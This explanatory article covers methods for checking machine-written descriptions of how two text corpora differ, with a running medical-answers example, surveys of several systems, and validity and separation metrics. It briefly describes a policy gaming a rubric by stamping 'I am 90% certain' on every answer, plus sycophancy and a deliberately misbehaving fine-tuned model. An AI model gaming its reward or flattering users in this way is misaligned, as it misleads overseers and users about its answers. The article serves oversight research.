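# Checking whether machine-written summaries of a dataset faithfully describe it

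## What is being checked, and why does it matter for training?

A language model can compare two collections of texts and describe in ordinary sentences how they differ. Researchers use these descriptions to explore large datasets and to find out how further training has changed a model. Increasingly, they also turn the descriptions into scoring criteria for training other models. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) defines the task as finding a short statement that is true more often of texts from one source than of texts from another. Its examples range from what the inputs that trigger an artificial neuron have in common ("is military-related") to how opinions on Twitter shifted from one year to the next ("is optimistic about the pandemic"). A fluent description can be false, or true but irrelevant, so someone has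 to check it against the texts.

In an invented example, a research group collects 1,000 medical questions and two answers to each, one from a medical expert and one from a language model. A second language model is given some answers of both kinds and reports that the experts more often "state how certain the advice is". The group then checks all 2,000 answers and finds that 620 expert answers and 410 model answers do this.

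### The terms

Each set of 1,000 answers is a *corpus*, a collection of texts. The group mainly wants to learn about the *distribution* behind each corpus, which is the source that produced these texts and could produce more like them. A corpus is a *sample* from its distribution, just as a poll is a sample of voters, so figures from it are uncertain in the same way. Another 1,000 expert answers might contain 605 that state how certain the advice is, or 640.

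The quoted phrase is a *predicate*, a property that is true or false of a single text. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Datasets in Words*, treat a predicate as a function that returns 1 or 0. Their predicate "discusses the U.S. Election" returns 1 for a question about whether Georgia is a swing state, although the question contains neither "U.S." nor "election". A keyword count would miss this question, so a person or model, called the *judge*, has to decide whether the predicate holds. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, asked three crowdworkers how certain they were that a predicate held for a text, and averaged their answers.

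The figure of 620 depends on how strict the judge is. A strict judge would say that "this usually clears up within a week" doesn't state how certain the advice is, while a lenient one would say it does. Zhong and colleagues conceded in their 2022 paper that there is no canonical way to interpret a hypothesis expressed in words. They gave the example of annotators from different social backgrounds, who disagree about which sentences are offensive.

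The model that writes the candidate descriptions is the *proposer*. It typically receives only a small part of each corpus, and a pattern in that part may be due to chance. A fair test therefore uses *held-out data*, texts that the proposer never received. (The group in the example should therefore leave the answers that the proposer received out of its count.) For their 2023 benchmark, Zhong and colleagues gave the system half of each corpus and kept the other half for validation. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, compare a model before and after a change by giving both versions the same prompts. They split the data by prompt, so that all answers to a given prompt fall on the same side. Answers to the same prompt resemble each other, so dividing them between the two sides would put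 near-copies of what the proposer received into the test data.

The remaining terms come from reinforcement learning, where a model produces responses and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The model being trained is the *policy*, each response it produces during training is a *rollout*, and the score is the *reward*. A *rubric* is a list of written criteria, often weighted, that a judge uses to determine the reward. The rubrics in *RELAY* (2026) include negative weights, which act as penalties.

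A rubric can itself be a description of differences. In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model compares a stronger "teacher" model's answers with the policy's own rollouts and writes the rubric from the contrast. In the medical example, "states how certain the advice is" would become a criterion, and every rollout that met it would earn reward. Training would then carry any mistake in the description into the model's behaviour.

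### Why people do not simply read the texts

Reading the two corpora in the example would take about 33 hours at one minute per answer, which is tedious but feasible. Reading every response generated during training is much less feasible. Hong and colleagues sample eight rollouts for each of about 17,000 mathematics problems, which produces about 136,000 responses in a single pass.

People also misjudge datasets that they think they know. Several research groups had used a dataset named SUBJ to test whether models can tell subjective sentences from objective ones. When Zhong, Snell and colleagues ran their system on it, it output "is a quote from a film review" for the subjective class and "is a plot summary of a film" for the objective class. They checked the 2004 paper that introduced SUBJ and found that its makers had indeed collected review snippets and plot summaries. Zhong had also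 missed this in an earlier paper.

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend. They had been looking for ways for people to supervise systems that are too large or complicated to check directly, which they call scalable oversight. People cannot read everything a model learns from, and Zhong and colleagues hoped that automatic descriptions would let people oversee it anyway.

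### One text and many

Anyone can check the claim "This answer states how certain the advice is" by reading the answer. But "Experts more often state how certain the advice is" compares two corpora, so no single text can confirm or refute it. The claim is true even though 380 expert answers don't mention certainty.

Checking a pair of answers works little better. If one expert answer and one model answer are drawn at random, only the expert answer satisfies the predicate in about 37% of draws, which fits the description. In about 16%, only the model answer does, which suggests the opposite. In the rest, the two answers agree and the draw is uninformative. Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One Output*, interviewed thirteen researchers who work with language models, and one complained that "a single output from model A could have also come from model B."

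The usual solution is to break the claim about corpora into many judgments about individual texts, then count the results. It took some engineering to get proposers to produce claims that could be checked this way. Without constraints, the GPT-3 model that Zhong, Snell and colleagues used in 2022 tended to produce completions such as "is more positive, while sentences from group 0 are ungrammatical". The second half describes a whole group, but their checking model could only assess individual texts, so they blocked the proposer from outputting words like "group".

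However, counting only works for properties that a single text can have. "The expert answers are more varied" might be true and important, but it can't be checked by counting the varied answers, because variety is a property of the whole set.

A deeper difficulty, which Reif and colleagues drew from their interviews, is that natural language has "no agreed-upon units of variation". Height has standard units, but two corpora can differ in length, tone, vocabulary, the order of the advice, the drugs they mention, and in ways nobody has thought to name. One interviewee had asked a model for stories about a boy and his pet and got many plots, all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido. "Is that similar?" the interviewee asked. The answer depends on whether one compares plots or names. Writing a predicate means choosing a unit like these, and there is no complete list of units to check the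 choice against.

### Five kinds of claim

Descriptions mix claims that need quite different evidence. The example supplies one of each kind.

| Kind of claim | In the example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Some expert answers state how certain the advice is | One such answer |
| Prevalence | 62% of expert answers do | Judgments on a random sample of expert answers, and some idea of how often the judge errs |
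| Comparison | Expert answers do so more often than model answers | The same judgments, by the same standard, on both corpora |
| Cause | Clinical experience makes experts do so | An experiment, or a comparison that rules out rival explanations |
| Recommendation | The model should do so too | Evidence that its answers get better when it does, and a view of what "better" means |

Everyday wording obscures how many rows a statement covers. "Experts state how certain their advice is" gives no number, so a reader may take it to mean some experts, most of them or all. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) makes this point with the sentence "children like sweets", and warns that replacing a quantity with such a sentence can broaden the original finding. The sentence about experts has 380 counterexamples if it means "all", and if it means "some"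 it is also true of the model, so it no longer describes a difference between the two.

People most often overreach when they move from a comparison to a causal claim. In a dataset of spam messages, Zhong, Snell and colleagues got the description "has a higher number of hyperlinks", which is a comparison. To test whether links also caused a classifier trained on that dataset to label messages as spam, they gave it ten of their own research messages, each with a link. The classifier labeled all ten as spam, then labeled all ten as legitimate after they removed the links. The test was small, but it was the right kind because they changed only the supposed cause.

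Often nobody can run such a test. The 2023 system of Zhong and colleagues compared accounts of happy moments and found that women's accounts more often "mention children or family". This could be because family matters more in women's relationships, but the finding fits equally well with the paper's suggestion that women may mention people of every sort more often.

A common explanation for sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users, is that human raters like agreement and the models learned it from them. This explanation assumes that a preference for agreement is widespread in the training data. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) tests that assumption on three datasets of human preferences and finds no broad preference for validation. The preference appears only with particular mixtures of claims, users and instructions to the annotators.

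A count of texts cannot support a recommendation on its own. Anyone who adds a rubric criterion because experts do something more often is assuming, even if they don't say so, that the experts' answers are better and that this habit is part of the reason.

### Four questions about a description

Someone checking a description may want to know whether it is true of the data, whether it names the difference that matters, whether it leaves out anything important, or whether it is safe to use as a training target. A good result on one of these questions is only weak evidence of a good result on the others.

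The description in the example is true. The predicate holds for 62% of one corpus and 41% of the other, and researchers call this gap of 21 percentage points the predicate's *validity*. Researchers choose how large a gap must be to count. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) accepts any gap above 1%, so 620 answers against 609 would pass.

Whether the difference matters depends on what the group wanted to learn. Zhong and colleagues gave an extreme example in 2023. Someone compares high-scoring with low-scoring essays to learn about writing style, and the system returns "achieves higher scores". This description has a validity of 1, the maximum, but is useless. The medical case could be subtler. Suppose the experts typed their answers into a form with a box headed "How sure are you?", and the model had no such box. The form is then a *confound*, a third factor that makes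 an unimportant property look distinctive, and the description reflects the form more than the expertise. Conversely, "warns about dangerous drug combinations" would matter a great deal, but it isn't a difference if it holds for 300 answers in each corpus.

Completeness is harder to check. Suppose someone guesses "expert" whenever an answer states its certainty and "model" otherwise. They will correctly label 620 expert answers and 590 model answers, or 60.5% of the total, compared with 50% for random guessing. If a careful reader could tell the two corpora apart nine times in ten, this description must miss most of the differences between them. Perhaps the experts also ask what other medicines the patient takes. Adding descriptions does not always help, because proposers repeat themselves. For example, the 2023 system produced two descriptions of customer reviews that both mentioned complaints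 about rude staff, one adding that the staff were unprofessional and the other that they were unhelpful.

A description can be true, important and reasonably complete, and still make a bad training target. A policy that earns reward for stating how certain its advice is can add "I am 90% certain" to every answer. All 1,000 answers then meet the criterion, although only 620 of the experts' did, because "more often" sets no upper limit. The 90% also need not bear any relation to how often the advice is right. Human raters may not notice this. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) cites evidence that people judge assertive responses to be more factual than they are. Conversely, "gives the usual dose" might be equally common in both corpora, and so false as a description of the difference, but still be sensible to reward.

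## How does a language model arrive at a description of a difference?

Researchers usually split the task of describing a difference into two steps. The first produces candidate sentences from a small or condensed version of the data, and the second goes back to more of the data to count how often each candidate holds. The research group in the medical example could instead paste all 2,000 answers into one prompt and ask how the experts' answers differ from the model's. Most systems don't do this because early models could not take in that much text, and a model that receives everything at once still has to notice a pattern and judge how common it is in the same step. The main designs differ in how they condense the data for the first step, and each loses different information.

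### Propose, then verify

Later systems followed the design of the 2022 system by Zhong and colleagues, which used GPT-3 to propose descriptions. GPT-3 had a limit of 2,048 tokens (word fragments), so the prompt had room for only five texts from each corpus. The prompt listed the ten texts and ended with an unfinished sentence, "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1", which GPT-3 completed.

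Five texts per corpus is very few when the corpora overlap. If the group in the medical example draws five answers at random from each corpus, statements of certainty are more common in the expert answers in only about 65% of draws. In the rest, they are equally common in both or more common in the model's answers.

Zhong and colleagues therefore looked for texts that would make the contrast clearer. They trained a classifier, a smaller model that predicts which corpus a text comes from, and ranked the texts by its confidence. They drew the texts for each prompt from the top 5%, the top 20% or the whole corpus. For each of these three settings, they used ten sets of texts and generated two completions per set, which gave them 60 candidate descriptions.

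Extreme texts help the proposer because they remove most of the overlap. Suppose the classifier in the medical example relies mainly on expressions of certainty. Nearly all of the 50 expert answers in its top 5% might then contain one, while hardly any of the 50 model answers would. That contrast is easy for GPT-3 to detect, but it is close to 100% against 0%, when the real figures for the full corpora are 62% and 41%. Nothing in the prompt indicates that the answers were selected this way. The summary "Experts state how certain their advice is, and the model doesn't" would fit the answers in the prompt but exaggerate the difference between the corpora.

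Rare habits become even more overrepresented. If 20 expert answers (2% of the expert corpus) ask whether the patient is pregnant and no model answer does, those 20 could fill two fifths of the top 50. The classifier may also rely on something nobody cares about, such as the "How sure are you?" box on the experts' form, and the prompt will then be full of examples of it.

The second step corrects the size of the difference. A question-answering model, the verifier, receives one text from each corpus and a question such as "Is it true that sentence A is more positive?" It answers once for each order of the two texts. A candidate description scores 1 for the pair if the verifier answers yes only when the text from the target corpus comes first, 0 if it answers yes only in the reverse order, and ½ otherwise. Zhong and colleagues averaged these scores over 400 random pairs, this time drawn from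 the whole corpora, and kept the five best candidates. With a perfect verifier, "states how certain the advice is" would average about 0.605. The question about pregnancy would average 0.51, barely above the 0.5 of a useless description, so the re-ranking would probably discard it even though it describes a rare difference that the extreme sampling had found.

Verification also can't add candidates, so if none of the 60 names the difference that matters, the best of them still wins. To get better candidates, Zhong and colleagues trained GPT-3 on 302 descriptions, each with five texts that fit it and five that didn't. The two sides didn't overlap, so this training data resembled the extreme samples more than real corpora. Even after training, the proposer sometimes wrote something unrelated, repeated a description from its training data, or produced what they call "rants" about a single text.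 The verifier helped rule these out, but it was worse than a simple rule at telling whether a message contained a link, so the finding about links in spam came more from the proposer.

### Telling the proposer what the user wants to know

A classifier finds whatever separates two corpora, even if the difference doesn't interest the user. In their 2023 system, D5, Zhong and colleagues added the user's goal to the prompt. The goal includes where the texts come from, how they were divided into two corpora, who is asking, and what that person wants to understand. For instance, someone comparing patients' reports about two drugs might want to learn about side effects but not spelling.

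To measure the effect of the goal, they drew four candidates for each of 100 problems, two with the goal and two without it. Three of them rated all 400 without knowing which were which. They judged 79% of the candidates drawn with the goal fully relevant and 12% irrelevant, compared with 52% and 32% of those drawn without it.

A proposer that is given the goal might also guess from it. A model that knows it is comparing doctors with a chatbot could write "mentions clinical experience" without using the answers. The ratings are some evidence against this. The same three people scored how hard each candidate would be to think of in five minutes from the goal alone, on a scale from 0 to 2, and the average rose from 0.97 to 1.24 when the proposer had the goal. However, they agreed with each other less on these scores than on relevance, and the scores test for guessing only indirectly. Running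 the proposer with the goal and no texts would test for it more directly.

D5 also changed what went into the prompt, and some of these changes limit what the system can find:

- Each prompt held up to 25 texts from each corpus, cut off after 256 tokens. If an expert states the certainty at the end of a long answer, the proposer never receives it.
- The texts had to be balanced so that no single word was much more common on one side. This prevents trivial findings such as 'uses the word "hey" more often', but it also hides cases where a word really is the difference.
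- A second prompt removed comparisons, turning "is more likely to include slang" into "includes slang", which a judge can check against a single text.
- For the realistic problems, the prompt included a few example hypotheses. GPT-3 had written these and the researchers had picked the meaningful ones, so their taste influenced the search. They did confirm that the discoveries they reported differed from the examples.

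The 2026 system of Pope and colleagues still uses this basic design. Its proposer typically receives 20 pairs of responses and generates one hypothesis. The system does this separately for each group of related prompts, so it can find a change that affects only medical questions, for example, even when other changes affect everything.

### Comparing answers pair by pair

When two models answer the same prompts, a system can compare their answers prompt by prompt, which removes most differences in topic. Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024) built *VibeCheck* around such pairs. They define a "vibe" as an axis along which two answers can differ, with a description of each end, such as formal at the low end and friendly at the high end.

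Each round starts with a random sample of pairs, usually 20. GPT-4o reads them in small batches and lists the axes it finds in each. The system then groups axes with similar wording, and GPT-4o removes near-duplicates and shortens the list to about ten. Two other models judge where the answers in a larger set of pairs fall on each axis, again in both orders. The system keeps an axis only if the judges agree reasonably well and one of the two models being compared tends to score higher.

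VibeCheck differs most from the 2022 design in how it runs the next round. It uses the surviving axes to train a simple classifier that predicts which model wrote which answer. It then sends the pairs the classifier gets wrong back to GPT-4o and asks for axes not yet on the list. Dunlap and colleagues found that new axes stopped helping much after three to five rounds. That might mean that few differences were left, or that GPT-4o could not name the ones that remained.

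One comparison suggests that the second explanation is sometimes right. An earlier study recruited 200 people to read human and ChatGPT answers to the same questions, and compiled a list of differences. VibeCheck found most of them, but missed that ChatGPT may make up facts and that it answers the literal question while people pick up hidden meanings. Dunlap and colleagues suspect that the proposer, GPT-4o, missed these differences because it may share the weaknesses it was supposed to identify.

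Merging similar axes loses information too. The instructions to GPT-4o give "emotional tone" and "empathy" as an example of two axes to combine, but an angry answer has plenty of emotion and no empathy, and a single merged axis can't capture that difference. Dunlap and colleagues also warn that running VibeCheck again can produce different axes.

VibeCheck's proposer receives only a sample of the pairs. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes a version that covers all of them. For every prompt, a language model receives both responses and notes how they differ. The system converts the notes into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings, and uses these to group similar notes into clusters. The language model then summarises each cluster as one testable hypothesis, such as "Provides short and concise answers". The system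 decides which model each hypothesis describes, and drops any cluster in which fewer than 65% of the notes point to the same model.

The 65% rule removes moderate differences in common habits and keeps lopsided differences in rare ones. This follows if the note-taker mentions a habit whenever only one of the two responses has it, and the two responses are otherwise independent. A habit found in 62% of responses on one side and 41% on the other then passes, because 70% of the notes about it point in the same direction. At 55% and 45%, the figure is only 60% and the rule drops the habit, although with 1,000 responses a side a ten-point gap is very unlikely to be chance. At 2% and 0.5%, the figure is 80% and the habit passes.

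The assumption about the note-taker is optimistic, because a model comparing two long answers may mention only the most striking differences. Some differences also can't be seen in any single pair of answers. For example, the researcher who kept getting stories about a boy named Joe could not have noticed the repetition by comparing one story from each of two models.

### Finding the pattern in numbers and naming it afterwards

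In the designs described so far, a language model finds the difference by reading. The alternative is to find the difference statistically across the whole corpus and use the language model only to name it.

The 2024 method of Zhong and colleagues connects the two approaches. They wanted the predicates that best explain a dataset, but a phrase like "discusses sports" cannot be improved in small steps the way a number can. So they replaced each predicate with a direction in embedding space, which gives every text a score, and adjusted the direction until the scores explained the data as well as possible. They then sorted a sample of texts by score and asked a language model what kind of text tends to come late in the list. The model proposed several predicates, and the system preferred those whose yes-or-no values correlated best with the scores. After that, the system repeatedly removed the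 least useful predicate, fitted a new direction in its place and named it in the same way.

The name chosen in the last step can fail to match the statistical result. When Zhong and colleagues clustered encyclopedia entries with known categories, the closest match for "artist" was "music", and "animal" and "plant" both matched "a specific species of plant or animal".

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) addressed an earlier problem, which is that a direction that predicts well may not correspond to anything a person could name. Their system, HypotheSAEs, first breaks the embeddings into parts that are easier to name. Each embedding in their experiments has 1,536 numbers, and each number mixes many aspects of the text. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small neural network that learns to convert the embedding into a short list of active features,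 chosen from a dictionary of about a thousand, and then rebuild the embedding from that list. Training minimises the squared error between the original and rebuilt embeddings. Because only a few features may be active for each text, a feature tends to represent one recognisable thing, such as food poisoning in restaurant reviews. Training does not use information about which corpus a text belongs to.

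The second step selects the features that predict the corpus, or some other target such as a star rating. Movva and colleagues used the lasso, a form of regression that penalises large weights. For numerical targets it minimises

(1/N) · ‖y − Zβ‖² + λ · ‖β‖₁

where y holds the target for each of the N texts, Z holds the feature values, and β holds one weight per feature. The last term adds up the absolute sizes of the weights. As λ grows, more weights become exactly zero and their features drop out, so the researchers adjusted λ until the number of remaining features equalled the number of hypotheses they wanted. The lasso has a known side effect: when two features usually occur together, it often keeps one and drops the other. If experts who state their certainty also tend to cite studies, the list might mention only the studies.

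In the third step, GPT-4o receives ten texts in which a feature is strongly active and ten in which it is weakly active, and suggests what distinguishes them. It does this three times. A cheaper model applies each suggestion to 200 texts, and the system keeps the suggestion that best matches the feature.

Movva and colleagues also proved a limit on how much a bad name can cost. Let S be the gap in the average target between texts that have a property and texts that lack it, with the target on a scale from 0 to 1. Then

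S(name) ≥ S(feature) − δ

where δ measures the mismatch between the name and the feature. It depends on *recall*, the share of texts with the feature active that fit the name, and on *precision*, the share of texts fitting the name that have the feature active. For rare features, δ is roughly 1 minus the smaller of the two. If a feature has a gap of 0.30 and its name has recall and precision of 0.9, the name is sure to have a gap of about 0.19 or more. If precision falls to 0.6, the bound drops below zero and guarantees nothing. The system's own check gives only a rough idea of δ, because its 200 texts all activate the feature to some degree. A name could pass and still fit many texts in which the feature is off.

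HypotheSAEs produced 20 hypotheses each for headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in Congress, and 45 of the 60 were statistically significant on new texts. The 2024 method of Zhong and colleagues reached 24, and the other two baselines reached 23 and 20. A hypothesis counted only if it added something to the other 19 in its list. This penalized paraphrases, which the lasso is good at avoiding. Movva and colleagues gave the baselines a generous budget, up to 50 times the cost and running time of their own system. Even so, the two baselines that use language models to check every text were limited to 20,000 of the 200,000 reviews.

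A predictive hypothesis can still be as uninformative as "achieves higher scores" was for the essays. One baseline predicted restaurant ratings slightly better than HypotheSAEs, partly by using the hypothesis that a review "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience".

A toolkit from December 2025, *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, simplifies the procedure. It uses a ready-made autoencoder rather than training a new one for each dataset. This autoencoder has 65,536 features and was trained on the internal activity of the language model Llama 3.3 70B as it processed chat conversations. Llama processes each document, and the toolkit records which features become active anywhere in it. The toolkit then subtracts each feature's frequency in one corpus from its frequency in the other. A language model writes new labels for the 200 features with the largest gaps,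 and another turns the labels into at most ten hypotheses, which a judge checks against every response. This showed, for example, that Grok-4 clarified ambiguities 20 percentage points more often than nine other leading models. Producing the hypotheses took between an eighth and half as many tokens as pair-by-pair comparison.

This design can lose information about the data in at least three places. A feature counts as present in an answer if it activates even once, so an answer with a single "probably" looks the same as one that hedges every sentence. The toolkit can also find only what its dictionary of features already covers. About 4,000 of those features have no description, possibly because the company that released the dictionary removed many harmful ones, in which case a difference in harmful content could go unnoticed. Labels can also be oddly indirect. In a test with responses written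 in an "organized" tone, a top feature had the label "Q/A transition points in educational content".

### Sets of images

The same designs work for pictures. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (2023) named the image version of the task *set difference captioning*. Its system, VisDiff, writes a caption for each sampled image and has a language model compare the captions. According to *ImageSet2Text* (2025), it does this in three rounds of ten images, and a ranker then sorts the 30 resulting candidates. Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues adapted the method to street scenes in *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* (2026). They cut out individual cars or pedestrians, because a description of a whole scene easily misses them, and showed a model 20 cut-outs from each set in each of three rounds. A second model then scored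 the candidates against both full sets. They also tried a version with no second model, in which a single model received 100 images from each set and ranked its own findings. When they completely mixed the two sets so that no difference remained, this version still reported the original difference in 35% of cases. The images still formed two recognisable groups, and the model apparently described those groups without checking which set they were in. *LatentDiff* (2026) applies the features-first approach to images and aims to find differences that affect only a small share of a set.

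### How much of the data each design reads

The systems differ greatly in how much material they give the model that writes the description, and in how much data they use to compute the numbers used to select it.

| System | What the writing model receives | What the selection uses |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues, 2022 | 5 texts per corpus in each prompt, at most 150 per corpus in total | 400 random pairs |
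| Zhong and colleagues, 2023 | Up to 25 texts per corpus in each prompt | Half of each corpus |
| Dunlap and colleagues | Usually 20 pairs in each of three rounds | A few hundred pairs |
| *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* | Every pair, one at a time, then only the notes | Notes on every pair |
| Movva and colleagues | 20 texts for each attempt to name a feature | Every training text, as features |
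| *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* | Labels of 200 features | Every text, as features |
| Truetsch and colleagues | 20 images per set in each of three rounds | Both sets in full |

In the 1,000 pairs, 20 expert answers ask about pregnancy. A random sample of five expert answers includes one of these about 10% of the time, and the other four then give the proposer no reason to mention pregnancy. A random sample of 60 pairs includes at least one about 70% of the time, but has the same problem. A model that compares all 1,000 pairs sees all 20 and could note each one, though the notes still have to end up in the same cluster.

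Counting features would give the exact result, 20 against 0, if there is a feature for pregnancy. A dictionary of a thousand features learned from these answers might not include one. The ready-made dictionary is more likely to include one, but the feature would reach the model writing the hypotheses only if its gap of two percentage points were among the 200 largest out of more than 60,000. The model would then receive the label "questions about pregnancy" but none of the answers behind it.

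## How is one claimed difference tested against the data?

In the medical example, "states how certain the advice is" holds for 62% of the expert answers and 41% of the model's. The group must now measure the gap and estimate how likely chance alone would be to produce one this large, and both steps assume a reliable judge.

### The size of the gap

The simplest measure is the description's validity, here 0.62 − 0.41 = 0.21. The formula that Zhong and colleagues gave in 2023 also allows for a judge who is unsure:

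V(h) = (average of T(h, x) over the first corpus) − (average of T(h, x) over the second corpus)

where h is the description, x is a text, and T(h, x) is the judge's certainty, from 0 to 1, that h is true of x. With yes-or-no judgments the two averages are simply the prevalences. A useless description has a V of 0, and a negative V means that the description fits the second corpus better.

The score that the 2022 system of Zhong and colleagues averaged over random pairs of texts estimates *classification accuracy*, the share of pairs in which the description points to the right text, with ties counting as half. With prevalences p and q, it is

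p(1 − q) + ½[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] = (1 + p − q)/2 = (1 + V)/2

which is 0.605 for the medical example. So for a yes-or-no predicate, classification accuracy and validity contain the same information on different scales.

Some judges give a graded score, such as 0 to 100, and researchers then usually report the *AUC* (area under the curve). This is the probability that a random text from the first corpus scores higher than a random text from the second, with ties counting as half. For yes-or-no judgments, the AUC equals classification accuracy, so it is also 0.605 here. Graded scores can reveal differences that yes-or-no judgments miss. For example, an expert's "I am 90% certain" and a model's "probably" might both get a yes, and so tie, but a graded judge could score the expert's answer higher.

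None of these numbers shows where the gap lies on the scale from 0% to 100%. Prevalences of 62% and 41%, 21% and 0%, or 100% and 79% all give a V of 0.21. At 21% and 0%, every answer with the property comes from an expert. At 100% and 79%, nearly every answer has the property, and all the answers without it come from the model.

### How often a description applies, and how often it is then right

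*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* therefore replaces the single score with two. The judge sees a prompt and both models' responses in random order, and either picks the response that better fits the hypothesis or says that neither fits better. A pick is correct if that response came from the model the hypothesis names.

frequency = (right picks + wrong picks) / all prompts

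accuracy = right picks / (right picks + wrong picks)

The older kind of score, right picks minus wrong picks as a share of all prompts, equals frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1).

In the medical example, suppose the judge picks an answer only if that answer states its certainty and the other doesn't. If the two answers to each question are independent, the judge makes a pick for 52% of questions and is right in 70% of those. But suppose that whenever the model states its certainty, the expert answering the same question does too. Then both state it for 410 questions, which are ties, and only the expert states it for another 210. Frequency falls to 21% and accuracy rises to 100%, but the combined score is 0.21 in both cases.

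Researchers compared the language model Qwen 2.5 7B with a version that others had trained on risky financial advice to make it misbehave more generally. They tested hypotheses about the differences on 500 held-out prompts from real conversations. One hypothesis was that the retrained model "provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful". It was right every time it applied, but it applied to only 3.4% of prompts, or about 17 of them. Another was that the retrained model's responses are much shorter. It was right 94.2% of the time it applied, and it applied to 82.6% of prompts. The scores combining accuracy and frequency are 0.034 for harmful advice and 0.73 for shorter responses, so sorting by that score would rank harmful advice far lower.

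Sorting by accuracy alone has the opposite weakness, because a hypothesis that applies once and is right once also scores 100%. The harmful-advice hypothesis has better support, because a judge picking by coin toss would get 17 out of 17 right only about once in 131,000 tries.

Frequency can differ from prevalence because the judge is also told to answer "neither" when both responses show the behaviour equally. If two models both gave harmful advice on every prompt, the frequency could be close to zero. The instructions also include a series of tie-breakers, which make the judge more likely to pick a side and so probably raise the frequency.

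Some properties can be checked automatically, without a judge. When the researchers compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the hypothesis that the newer one uses more tables had a frequency of 11.4%. A search for table formatting found tables in 0.7% of the older version's responses and 13.9% of the newer one's, a gap of about the same size.

### Descriptions that are too broad or too narrow

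A sentence can pass all of these tests and still poorly describe the pattern that made it pass. Suppose the experts usually give odds in numbers, such as "nine in ten" or "a 5% risk". The description "includes a number" is too broad because it also fits doses and dates, and "includes a percentage" is too narrow because it misses "nine in ten". Both descriptions would probably still show a gap between the corpora.

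A description that is too broad has low precision, and one that is too narrow has low recall. Calculating either requires knowing which texts have the pattern without relying on the description. Methods that use sparse autoencoders get this information from whether a feature is active in each text.

In 2024 the research group EleutherAI tested explanations of such features by treating each one as a classifier that predicts where the feature is active. Its example is a feature that responds to the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" has high recall and low precision, while "'stop' after 'don't'" has high precision and low recall.

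In the group's *detection* test, a language model receives an explanation and must pick out the texts in which the feature is active. The test uses 50 such texts, with activation ranging from weak to strong, and 20 random texts in which the feature is inactive. EleutherAI acknowledges that the random texts are a weak check on precision. Few random texts contain the word "stop", so the overly broad explanation would rarely be wrong. Texts that activate a similar feature make better counterexamples. In the medical case, these would be answers full of doses.

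EleutherAI also had a model write new texts to fit an explanation and checked whether they activated the feature. For a significant fraction of explanations, the new texts didn't. This could mean that the explanations left out something essential or that the model wrote poor examples. Explanations written from only the most strongly activating texts were also too narrow. The 2022 system of Zhong and colleagues could have had a similar problem, because its prompts were filled with extreme texts.

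### How much a wording error can cost

The bound that Movva and colleagues proved on the cost of a bad name also works in the other direction, because a name can predict better than its feature. In full, it reads:

|S(Ẑ) − S(Z)| ≤ δ

δ = (1 − min{precision, recall}) / min{Pr[Z = 0], Pr[Ẑ = 0]}

Z is 1 for a text in which the feature is active, Ẑ is 1 for a text that fits the wording, and each is 0 otherwise. S, which Movva and colleagues call the *separation*, is again the gap in the average target. In the medical example, the target would be 1 for an expert answer and 0 for a model answer. Pr[Z = 0] is the share of texts in which the feature is inactive, and Pr[Ẑ = 0] is the share that don't fit the wording.

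If a wording has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.8, and the smaller of the two shares in the denominator is 0.95, then δ = (1 − 0.8)/0.95 ≈ 0.21. If the feature's separation is 0.30, the wording's separation is between 0.09 and 0.51. The value of δ tends to be larger for more common features. If the feature were active in half of all texts, δ would be at least 0.4, so the range would include zero and the guarantee would no longer hold.

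The 0.09 is a worst case, which assumes that the mismatches between wording and feature fall on the texts where they lower the separation most. If the mismatches were unrelated to the target, and the feature were active in 5% of texts, the wording would keep a separation of about 0.27. The bound therefore explains how a good feature can produce a bad sentence, but it is a poor substitute for testing the sentence on new texts, which Movva and colleagues also did.

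Separation also differs from validity, although the two can be equal. Separation compares texts that have a property with texts that lack it, while validity compares one corpus with the other. Experts wrote 60% of the answers that state their certainty and 39% of those that don't, so the separation is 0.21, the same as the validity. But for the question about pregnancy, which appears in 20 expert answers and no model answers, the separation is about 0.51 and the validity is 0.02.

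Movva and colleagues report a similar case for news headlines. Headlines that mention photography or images had the largest separation on their list, 0.26, but an AUC of only 0.51. Headlines that mention a surprising action had half the separation, 0.13, but an AUC of 0.58. A mention of photography is a better clue when it is present, but few headlines contain one. An editor choosing between two headlines might care more about separation, while someone explaining why headlines succeed in general would care more about AUC.

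### Why the test needs fresh texts

Suppose a proposer writes 60 candidate descriptions, none of which captures a real difference because each is true of half the texts in both corpora. The judge checks every candidate on 200 texts from each corpus. The measured gaps will scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the largest of the 60 will typically be about 12 points. Anyone who reports the best candidate's score will therefore claim a validity of about 0.12 for a description whose expected gap on new texts is zero.

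Systems that select candidates by their scores need a second set of texts for the final measurement, because selection tends to inflate those scores. The 2023 system of Zhong and colleagues used the first half of the data both to write and to filter its candidates. The description "mentions lack of legroom", from a comparison of two airlines' reviews, had a validity of 0.38 in that half and 0.16 in the held-out half. Selection can explain little of that drop, because the reported p-value implies that the 0.38 had a standard error of only about 0.03. A model judged the first half and crowdworkers judged the second, which probably accounts for most of the difference.

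Splitting the data by prompt matters most when each prompt has many responses. Pope and colleagues used TruthfulQA, whose 817 questions invite common misconceptions. The dataset was too small for their purposes, so they drew 20 to 100 responses to each question. Splitting those responses at random would have put every question on both sides of the split.

### Could it be chance?

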